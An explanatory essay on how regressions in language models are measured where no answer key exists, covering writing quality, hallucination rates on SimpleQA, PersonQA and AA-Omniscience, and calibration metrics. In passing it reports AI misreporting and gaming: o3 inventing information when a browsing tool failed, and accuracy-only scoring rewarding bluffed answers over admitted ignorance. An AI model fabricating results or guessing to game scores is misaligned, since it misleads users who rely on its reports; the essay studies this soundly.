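# Measuring regressions in AI skills that lack ground truth

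## What counts as a regression when there is no answer key

A regression occurs when a newer or further-trained model does worse at some skill than the model before it. Researchers can find one fairly easily where ground truth exists, meaning an agreed correct answer against which they can check an output, such as the answer to a sum. Much of what people ask of language models, such as a short story or advice on whether to take a job, has no agreed correct answer, so a claim that models have become worse at these things depends heavily on how someone measured the decline.

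One such claim appears in *Requests for Startups*, a list of ideas that the American start-up investor Y Combinator wants founders to pursue. In the Winter 2027 list, under the title "LLMs That Write Well", Jared Friedman writes that language models became worse at writing as they became better at code and mathematics, and that current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. He calls this "not just a temporary glitch, but a structural issue", because the rewards that make models good at code also flatten voice and style. He adds that the major labs will always put coding ahead of style if forced to choose, which is a commercial reason. Fogarty (2026) reprinted the entry in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, a newsletter piece of 16 November 2026. Friedman states a common complaint unusually crisply, but he names no models, cites no test, and combines two different explanations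 without distinguishing them.

### How training came to favour checkable tasks

Developers make a language model in two phases. They first train a base model to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous body of writing. All later training is called post-training, and it teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems. Most companies keep the details private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's model family down to the data and the checkpoints, the saved copies of the model from each stage. The base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, then went through three more stages. It learned to imitate written-out solutions, then to prefer the better of two candidate answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards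 (RLVR). For the larger model, the first phase took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

In RLVR, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The reward can simply be 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used this rule for mathematics. Where no reference answer exists, developers usually use a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences, to score the whole response. Reasoning training is a broader term than RLVR because it also includes imitating written-out reasoning.

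The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review quoted by Willison (2025), called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, points out that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve, and argues that this matters a great deal now that reinforcement learning works across many kinds of task. Mathematics and code share this asymmetry. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that open-ended writing has no such checker, and models optimised without one tend to produce fluent, low-quality text. This explains why developers put their effort into mathematics and code, but it does not establish that writing declined, because a skill that gets little direct training can stay the same or even improve through training on other skills.

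### Four skills, from most to least checkable

The complaints about newer models concern four skills, and truth is available for them in very different amounts.

Short factual questions come closest to having an answer key. A tester can look up the year a person was born, for example, but still has to decide how to score "I don't know".

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A single answer can't show whether this holds, and even a hundred answers at that confidence show it only roughly, because a perfectly calibrated model could by chance get anywhere from about 72 to 88 of them right. Calibration therefore has a ground truth, but only over a large batch of answers, and any errors in marking those answers also affect the calibration measurement.

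Judgement tasks, such as forecasting, strategy and philosophical argument, only sometimes have an answer key, and it usually comes late. An election forecast can be checked on a known day, but one result is little evidence of the forecast's quality, because a sensible forecast of 70% will look wrong three times in ten. The essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* describes forecasting as one of the more tractable kinds of such work and philosophy as the least tractable, partly because a good philosopher often rejects the question as posed, which an automatic checker cannot reward. It also warns that using another model to judge philosophical quality would pull the trained model towards the judge's existing views.

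Creative quality depends on readers' judgment. Two competent readers can disagree about a story without either being mistaken, and no later event will settle the disagreement. A tester can count clichés or ask a panel which of two stories it prefers, but both methods measure something narrower than quality.

### What a claim of regression has to state

At a minimum, a claim of regression needs two identified models, a task, the prompt and settings, the scorer, and a difference large enough to stand out from noise. Each of these can substantially change the conclusion.

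Whether a skill appears to have regressed depends on which models and tasks are compared. Ettinger and colleagues report results for two models with 32 billion parameters, Olmo 2 Instruct and the newer Olmo 3.1 Think. From the older model to the newer one, scores rise from 49.2 to 96.2 on MATH, a mathematics test, and fall from 37.2 to 30.9 on PopQA, a test of factual recall. The fall resembles Friedman's pattern, but in facts rather than style. However, the two models were built from different base models and trained on different data, so the comparison cannot show which change caused the six-point drop. The newer model also scored 69.1 against 38.0 on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, so a reader who picked that task would report a large improvement. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models under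 unchanged names, so a product name is not enough to identify a model.

The settings used in a test can hide a change in a model, as Kaplan's own experiment shows. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and tested it for traits such as self-interest. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until the share reached 90%. The experiment concerned safety rather than prose, but anyone who compares an old model with a new one at different reasoning settings runs the same risk. Asking more questions will not remove that risk. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the variation due to the choice of prompt,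 judge and sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into each answer) does not shrink as the number of test items grows.

The choice of scorer matters most for the skills that are hardest to check. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had Olmo 3 models write stories from prompts. An AI judge (a language model used to score other models) rated Olmo 3 Think's stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Over the same training, the variety of its stories, measured by how much they differed in meaning, fell by 63%. Whether its creative writing got better or worse depends on which of these measures is taken to define the skill.

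A gap between two scores can also be due to chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions, where a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparing two such models multiplies that by the square root of two, and the usual 5% threshold multiplies it by a further 1.96, so a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be luck. Giving both models the same questions, comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces the detectable gap to between 2 and 4 points, but many published gaps are smaller still. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reanalysed a well-known test and could not separate four of nine neighbouring pairs of models from noise, or six of nine after accounting for similarities between questions on the same subject. Kaplan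 adds two habits from older measurement sciences. One is to start by comparing a model with itself, to see how large a "change" appears when nothing has changed. The other is to state, when a test finds no decline, how big a decline it could have missed.

### Three readings of "inherent"

Friedman's word "structural" suggests that any decline a careful comparison finds would have been hard to avoid. People who call such a loss inherent can mean three quite different things.

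On the strict reading, any training that yields the reasoning gain also causes the loss, and no choice of data, reward or order of stages would preserve both the skill and the gain. On the reward reading, the loss comes from one kind of reward, such as a pass-or-fail check on the final answer, and a developer could avoid it by reaching the same gain another way. On the priorities reading, the skill declined because the developer spent its effort elsewhere, not because of the training method. Only on the strict reading is the loss inherent. On the other two, the regression is transitional, meaning that better methods or different choices could remove it while keeping the gain.

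Friedman's entry alternates between the reward reading (the same signals flatten style) and the priorities reading (labs will always choose coding). Neither amounts to the strict reading. The invitation to founders doesn't settle anything either, since a start-up could build a model that writes well but is poor at code.

In January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the problems with GPT-5.2's writing entirely to the company's priorities. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said that most of the effort had gone into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". Altman is well placed to know, but he also has an obvious interest in an explanation that implies the next version will be fine.

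The experiment by Yin and colleagues is directly relevant to the reward interpretation because it changed the reward and the training questions separately and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. They trained each version of a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts. The scores below are percentages. MATH500 and AIME both test mathematics, but AIME's problems are much harder. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge preferred the model's open-ended replies to those of a reference model.

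| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths questions, answer checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths questions, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Chat prompts, reward model; then maths questions, answer checker | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

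The mathematics gains are similar whatever the reward, but the conversational scores differ widely. Training on mathematics alone made the base model much better at conversation, though still well short of the model trained on chat. The only real regression is in the last row, where a round of maths RLVR after chat training cut the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. The Arena-Hard score did not show this drop, and AlpacaEval fell only to 60.4 when Yin and colleagues replaced competition mathematics with questions from many subjects. A second AI judge, given three of the models, awarded much lower scores (21.9 instead of 61.2 for the chat-trained model) but still put the chat-trained model well ahead.

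This is decent evidence against the strict reading for gains of this size, but weaker evidence about the largest models. The experiment used small models that did not reason at length, and answer checking kept a small advantage on the hardest competition problems. A defender of the strict reading could reply that the unavoidable loss begins at higher levels of capability.

RLVR may also not always be the stage that causes the regression. Karouzos and colleagues traced the variety of answers through Olmo 3's training and found that imitating reasoning traces from two other models removed 62% of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. RLVR applied directly to the base model preserved 93% of it. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared how three ways of training a reasoning model affect safety-related behaviour: imitation of reasoning traces,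 reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. All three caused losses, but the failures differed. Under neutral prompts, a toxicity score rose from 17.7% to 41.9% with imitation and to 31.4% with reinforcement learning, whereas stereotyping barely changed with imitation and increased most with reinforcement learning.

The strict reading is a claim about every possible training method. A single method that kept the whole gain without the loss would refute it, while failed attempts could only make it more plausible, which is why repair experiments matter so much. The toxicity result may offer the strict reading some support, since it appeared on more than one route, but it describes what happens by default, because the usual conversion aims at reasoning accuracy and makes no explicit attempt to preserve the other behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap*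 (2026) draws a similar lesson from research on the opposite trade-off, the "alignment tax", in which safety training may reduce usefulness. It recommends measuring both sides together and not assuming that the loss is unavoidable.

### Lost abilities and changed defaults

A lower score also doesn't show whether the model has lost an ability or only stopped using it by default. If adding one sentence to the prompt brings back the old prose, the ability is still there and only the default has changed. Most users will still see the regression because they will never add that sentence, but the distinction matters for working out what training destroyed.

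*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment on factual knowledge. A model learned one task almost perfectly and then began a second, and within 150 training steps its accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The experimenters then retrained it briefly on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that half recovered too, which could not have happened if the knowledge were gone, so they concluded that the model had not actually lost it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes more generally that accuracy at a single point in training cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

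A model can hold the relevant information while its answers get worse. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity separated the two kinds well. The models' own answers did not, and post-training made them worse by an average of 0.34 on a scale where zero means no ability to tell the classes apart. On a different judgement, whether a negated statement is true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. The same broad kind of training can therefore worsen one judgement and improve another, in both cases largely by changing how the model turns what it represents into an answer.

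Some losses don't fit neatly into either category. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much the characters, places and genres varied. Instruction-tuned models varied less than their base models. Asking them to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one go, recovered only part of the variety, so the loss was more than a default that a prompt could reset. But Springer and colleagues closed about 85% of the gap in their 2.5-billion-parameter model by changing the training so that the model kept the range of subjects it had learned as a base model. A loss can therefore be transitional even if no prompt tried so far fully reverses it.

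## Factual tests: more errors or more attempts

A decline should be easiest to establish on short factual questions, because they come with an answer key. OpenAI has published results from two such tests that appear to show a decline. SimpleQA has about four thousand short-answer questions on many subjects, and PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. Each response counts as right, wrong or not attempted, with replies such as "I don't know" counted as not attempted.

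Another language model usually does the sorting by comparing the response with a reference answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, with a reference answer of 24.8. Under its rules, "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. The answer "25" goes in a fourth group, partially correct, but in a three-way test it would have to count as right or wrong.

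Accuracy here means the share of all questions answered correctly, but the hallucination rate has no settled definition. If a model gives *c* right answers and *i* wrong ones and leaves *a* questions unattempted, a tester can divide the wrong answers by all questions, *i*/(*c* + *i* + *a*), or by attempts, *i*/(*c* + *i*), which measures how often an answer is wrong. Jackson and colleagues divide by all the questions the model didn't get right, *i*/(*i* + *a*), adding any partially correct answers to the denominator. Their rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer.

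### From o1 to o3

The figures that look like a decline come from the system card for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). A system card is the document on testing and safety that accompanies a release. OpenAI published this one on 16 April 2025, but its web copy is misdated 1 March 2024. On PersonQA, the older model o1 had an accuracy of 0.47 and a hallucination rate of 0.16. The newer o3 scored 0.59 and 0.33, so it gave more right answers and about twice as many wrong ones.

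OpenAI doesn't state the denominators in the card. It describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but if the two scores were both shares of attempts, they would add up to 1, and o1's add up to 0.63. The calculations below assume that both scores are shares of all questions. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) supports this for SimpleQA, because the right, wrong and abstained shares it lists for two models add up to 100%. PersonQA is probably scored the same way.

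On this assumption, o1 attempted 63% of the PersonQA questions and o3 attempted 92%. The table's figures are all percentages, and the rows after the first two are calculated from those two.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 47 | 59 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 16 | 33 |
| Not attempted, of all questions | 37 | 8 |
| Right, of attempts | 75 | 64 |
| Wrong, of attempts | 25 | 36 |
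| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 30 | 80 |

The error rate for the same responses therefore rises by about two-fifths, doubles, or increases more than two-and-a-half-fold, depending on the denominator. For every 100 questions, o3 made a net 29 more attempts. Of these net extra answers, 12 were right (about 41%) and 17 were wrong.

The pattern would still hold if OpenAI had divided only the errors by attempts. The attempt rate would have risen from about 56% to 88%, and accuracy on attempts would have fallen from 84% to 67%. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. OpenAI doesn't give the size of PersonQA in the card, but even with only 200 questions, a 17-point rise in the error rate would be about four standard errors.

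OpenAI favours the explanation that o3 answered more questions than o1, rather than that it knew less. It says that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, but that it needs more research to understand the cause. The fall in accuracy on attempts does not show a loss of knowledge. If o1 tended to skip the questions it found hardest, a model that knew exactly as much but attempted those questions would also get a smaller share of its attempts right. o3 could have matched o1 on every question that o1 attempted and still produced these totals by getting 12 of the 29 additional questions it attempted right.

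o3 could also have lost some of o1's right answers and gained others, because the totals show only the net change. One useful test would make o1 answer every question, to see whether it got at least 12 of the 37 questions in every 100 that it had skipped right, and so matched o3's accuracy. Another would let o3 withdraw its least certain answers until it attempted only 63% of the questions. If three-quarters of the remaining answers were right, o3 would be less cautious than o1 but just as reliable. The card contains neither test. The comparison also can't show how reasoning training affects factual recall, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train both models to reason.

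The change from o1 to o3 was smaller on SimpleQA, and OpenAI calls it minor. Accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.49 and errors from 0.44 to 0.51, so attempts went from 91% to 100%. Only two in nine of the net extra answers were right, a smaller share than on PersonQA. The two-point gain in accuracy is also less certain than it looks. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) listed o3 at 0.54 for accuracy and 0.46 for errors on SimpleQA without web access. OpenAI says these comparison figures come from the latest versions of its live models and may differ slightly from those at launch. The accuracy listed for o3 had thus risen five points with no change in the model's name, more than twice the original gap between o1 and o3.

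### What an error should cost

Whether o3 is the better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Someone collecting leads to check later may not mind a few false ones, whereas a lawyer who needs a date for a court filing would much prefer "I don't know". A simple way to express this is

score = accuracy − λ × error,

where λ is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. On PersonQA, o3 gains 12 points of accuracy and 17 points of error, so it beats o1 only when 17λ is less than 12, that is, when λ is below about 0.71. With no penalty, o3 leads by 12 points. When an error costs as much as a right answer earns, o1 leads by 31 to 26. (OpenAI rounded its scores, so the break-even point could lie anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8.)

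On SimpleQA, o3 outscores o1 only if the penalty λ is even lower, below roughly 0.29. At λ = 1, o3 trails o1 by five points, the same gap as on the other test, although OpenAI singled out the change on that test and called the SimpleQA change minor.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling the model the penalty for wrong answers. Each question would carry an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a deduction of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is better than the zero for "I don't know" exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the paper prints 2, which contradicts its own formula) and 90% gives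 9.

The break-even penalty of 0.71 corresponds to a threshold of about 41%, which is also the share of o3's net extra answers that were right. The two figures must match because extra answers raise the total score only if the share that is right exceeds the threshold. On these figures, o3's additional attempts help users who accept answers that are more likely wrong than right, and hurt users who don't.

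Most tests set the threshold at zero. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. For example, a model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it names a date, and no chance if it declines. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They conclude that developers who optimise for such scores are training models to bluff, and that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

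Kalai and colleagues trace the errors first to the base model. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a base model to invent answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions. Post-training could teach the model to decline those questions, but they argue that the usual scoring discourages this.

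The argument applies to RLVR, whose pass-or-fail reward has the same form as an accuracy-only test. A model that receives only this reward never gains by abstaining, which fits the view that the reward causes the regression. But an argument about incentives can only predict which way a model's behavior will shift, and it can't establish that this is what happened to o3. Three of the four people who wrote the paper worked at OpenAI, and they place much of the blame on the whole field's leaderboards.

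Two of OpenAI's smaller models provide better evidence that a reasoning model need not guess. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Per hundred questions, the newer model got two fewer right and 49 fewer wrong, so it would rank lower on an accuracy-only leaderboard but score higher if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.04 of the credit for a right one.

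OpenAI trained both models to reason by reinforcement learning, so it is hard to argue that such training forces a model to guess. But the pair is not a matched comparison, and it is the most favorable one available. Among the larger models in the GPT-5 card, the error rate fell only from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking, while accuracy barely changed, from 54% to 55%. In the same card, gpt-5-main, the faster model in the family, got 46% right and 47% wrong. The reasoning-trained gpt-5-thinking therefore did better than gpt-5-main on both measures, though the two may differ in many other ways.

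### Independent tests with a penalty

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, penalizes wrong answers in its own test, AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues at the company wrote the test's 6,000 questions with the help of an automated question writer. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without tools and are prompted to abstain when they aren't confident. The headline score is 100 × (right − wrong)/all questions, so λ is 1 and scores range from −100 to 100.

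In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates, as the test defines them, were 81% and 64%.

A low hallucination rate by this definition doesn't mean that a model's answers are trustworthy. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a rate of only 26%. Leaving partial answers aside, it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, against 49% for GPT-5. But when they answered, Haiku was right about 42% of the time and GPT-5 about 44%. The wide gap in their hallucination rates therefore came mostly from how often they answered, rather than how reliable their answers were. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard for the same test, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a model with about a billion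 parameters. A small model can achieve this by declining nearly every question. OpenAI gives the similar example of a model that knows no Māori and can safely say so, while one that knows a little has to judge each answer.

The best results rose quickly over the following year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a new top score of 13, mainly due to higher accuracy. By autumn 2026, the top score on the original version was 44, for GPT-6 Astra, and the highest accuracy was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put that model's hallucination rate at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. Because GPT-6 Astra makes fewer errors and gives more right answers, it scores higher than the older model at every value of λ, which was not the case for o3. GPT-5's rate had been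 81% a year earlier, so OpenAI's models have not become steadily more or less prone to guessing.

Comparisons over time also depend on the questions staying the same, and testers have good reasons to change them. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, they matter little for a model marked wrong on half the questions, but they could account for a quarter of the errors recorded for a model marked wrong on 12%. In 2025, Google researchers removed duplicates and wrong reference answers from SimpleQA to produce SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience by removing questions that had become too easy or were public, rewriting ambiguous or faulty ones and adding new ones. Models scored two points lower on average on the new version, 1.1, though the median drop was only 0.6. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributes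 the lower scores to the changed questions and not to any regression in the models.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59% in November, eight points above the figure for GPT-6 Astra in September. This difference doesn't establish a decline, because the September figure comes from the old questions and the November figure from the new ones. Removing questions that every model answers correctly can't change the rate, since they were never in its denominator, but new and rewritten questions can raise or lower it. Only running both models on the same version of the test could show whether GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more.

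The newest results also show that models with similar hallucination rates can differ widely in how many questions they answer wrongly. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because it didn't get 21% of the questions right and answered more than half of those wrongly. Grok 4's rate in 2025 was not much higher, at 64%, but it answered 39% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

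Fable 5.2 leads at a penalty of 1, but a stricter user might choose another model. At a penalty of 3, its score would fall to 43, and a model with a hallucination rate of 4% could beat that by getting only half the questions right. Artificial Analysis does not set a single penalty in its general ranking of models. Instead, the ranking gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because a headline score now gives some credit for abstaining.

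### Why long answers are harder to score

Many requests call for a long answer, such as a biography or an explanation, which can be partly right. A tester has to decide which statements count as factual claims, then check each one without an answer key. OpenAI used o3 for both steps when it tested the GPT-5 models on questions from two public tests, LongFact and FActScore. One run of o3 listed the claims in a response, and other runs took them in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

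For long answers, the choice between counting errors per response and per claim matters as much as the choice of denominator does for short answers. Suppose a model makes 20 claims in each response, and each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false. About 64% of its responses will contain at least one false claim. If it makes only ten claims per response, this drops to about 40%, although its claims are no more accurate. Scoring per claim avoids this problem, but it lets a model lower its error rate by padding its answers with safe, obvious statements.

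Neither method penalises a model for leaving out something important. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on a test of questions about code, because it more often omitted key facts. A count of false claims would miss that regression and might show it as an improvement.

The grader is a further source of error. OpenAI had people check claims that its grading model had extracted from a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, and they agreed with the model's verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. That may well be right, but the check covered only claims the grader had extracted, so it couldn't reveal false claims the grader had missed. Because people disagreed with a quarter of the grader's verdicts, small differences in score between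 models are weak evidence that one is more accurate.

OpenAI reported that in ChatGPT conversations, the share of claims with an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 78% fewer responses had at least one major error. On the public long-answer tests, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. On SimpleQA, a short-answer test, its error rate was only six points lower, 40% against 46%, so someone who looked only at short answers would have seen slight progress. Part of the contrast may be because a writer of long answers can leave out a doubtful detail without giving up the whole question. OpenAI also says that it made open-ended factual questions a particular focus of training.

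### What web search changes

All the SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience scores from 2025 and 2026 with a stated setting are for models without web access, so they measure what a model can recall. ChatGPT searches the web by default, so its users can get correct answers from web pages and not notice a decline in recall. Businesses that connect to the model directly, often without browsing, can still see the decline. Comparing an old model without search to a new one with search would show progress even if recall had declined. OpenAI ran its long-answer comparison both with and without search, and gpt-5-thinking's advantage over o3 was more than fivefold in each case.

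Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a test scored only on accuracy still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. Search also doesn't help with miscalculations, such as a wrong count of the letters in a word. Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for instance to recognise what an acronym in the question stands for.

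A model can also misreport whether its search worked. OpenAI gave models tasks that required browsing but made the browsing tool fail. It classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, for example because the model invented the missing information, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI had rewarded gpt-5-thinking in training for admitting when it could not complete a task.

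## Calibration scores and what they depend on

A model can express doubt without abstaining. OpenAI's o3 answered nearly every PersonQA question, which would do little harm if it reported low confidence in its wrong answers. Whether newer models do this is a question of calibration, which researchers usually measure with one of two scores. The two scores can move in opposite directions on the same answers.

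### Two scores for the same answers

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. Within each bin, the tester takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, then averages these gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *N* is the number of answers and *n*_b is the number in bin *b*. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each answer's confidence *c* and its outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

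Brier = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers 90% confidence and gets four of them right, and it gives the other five 60% and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points, so the ECE is their average, 0.15. For the Brier score, the penalty at 90% confidence is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, and at 60% it is 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 2.25, which divided by ten answers gives a score of 0.225.

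Now suppose the model gives all ten answers 60% confidence. Six of the ten are right, so the ECE drops to zero, although the confidence no longer helps anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score gets worse. The table also includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

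| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The Brier score behaves this way because it has three parts. If *a* is the overall accuracy, the score equals *a*(1 − *a*), plus the average squared calibration gap, minus a term that rewards separating groups of answers with different accuracies. In the first row this is 0.24 + 0.025 − 0.04. Misreporting confidence also can't improve a model's expected score. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, its expected Brier score is (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when the stated confidence *c* equals *q*.

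The *a*(1 − *a*) term is a drawback when comparing an old model with a new one. It is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, so a newer model can get a better Brier score by answering more questions correctly, even if its confidence is no better a guide to whether its answers are correct.

Real models can also have low calibration error while their confidence scores provide little useful information. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on calibration error alone brought the ECE close to zero but reduced accuracy to 25%, the level of random guessing. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) describes a correction to GPT-5-mini's stated confidences that cut the ECE on one dataset from 0.329 to 0.031. The Brier score fell only from 0.337 to 0.235, slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get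 by always giving 50% confidence.

### Where the confidence comes from

Both formulas require a confidence value, which a tester can obtain in several ways. One is to read the probability that the model assigns to the words or letters of its answer, but this requires access that companies often don't offer. The tester can also ask the model for a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated sampling, with 50 samples per question, so if 35 of them mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

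Token probabilities become hard to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the probability of the letter C is very high, however uncertain the model was earlier. Stated confidence percentages are easy to obtain but crude. In one of the paper's tests, 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from reasoning models.

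Methods of measuring confidence often disagree about individual answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and token probability across questions. A model could therefore appear to regress on one measure but not the other.

Even a single method can give different results on identical answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each model's answer, stated confidence and marking fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when reading its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed whether stated confidence or token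 probability had the lower ECE. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction, so two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

This may partly explain why studies disagree about the effect of post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence was worse calibrated in instruction-tuned models than in base models, with an average ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that instruction tuning consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence but worsened the calibration of token probabilities and agreement. The two studies used different tasks and languages. Zhang and colleagues also showed base models two worked examples but gave instruction-tuned models a written format, so the models they compared differed in prompt as well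 as training.

Some of the apparent damage from post-training may also depend on the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) presented the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer. This improved calibration by up to 26% and narrowed the gap between base and instruction-tuned models, without retraining.

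### The GPT-4 plot and later work

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The plots compare the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the four options in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with how often those options were right. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training made it significantly less so.

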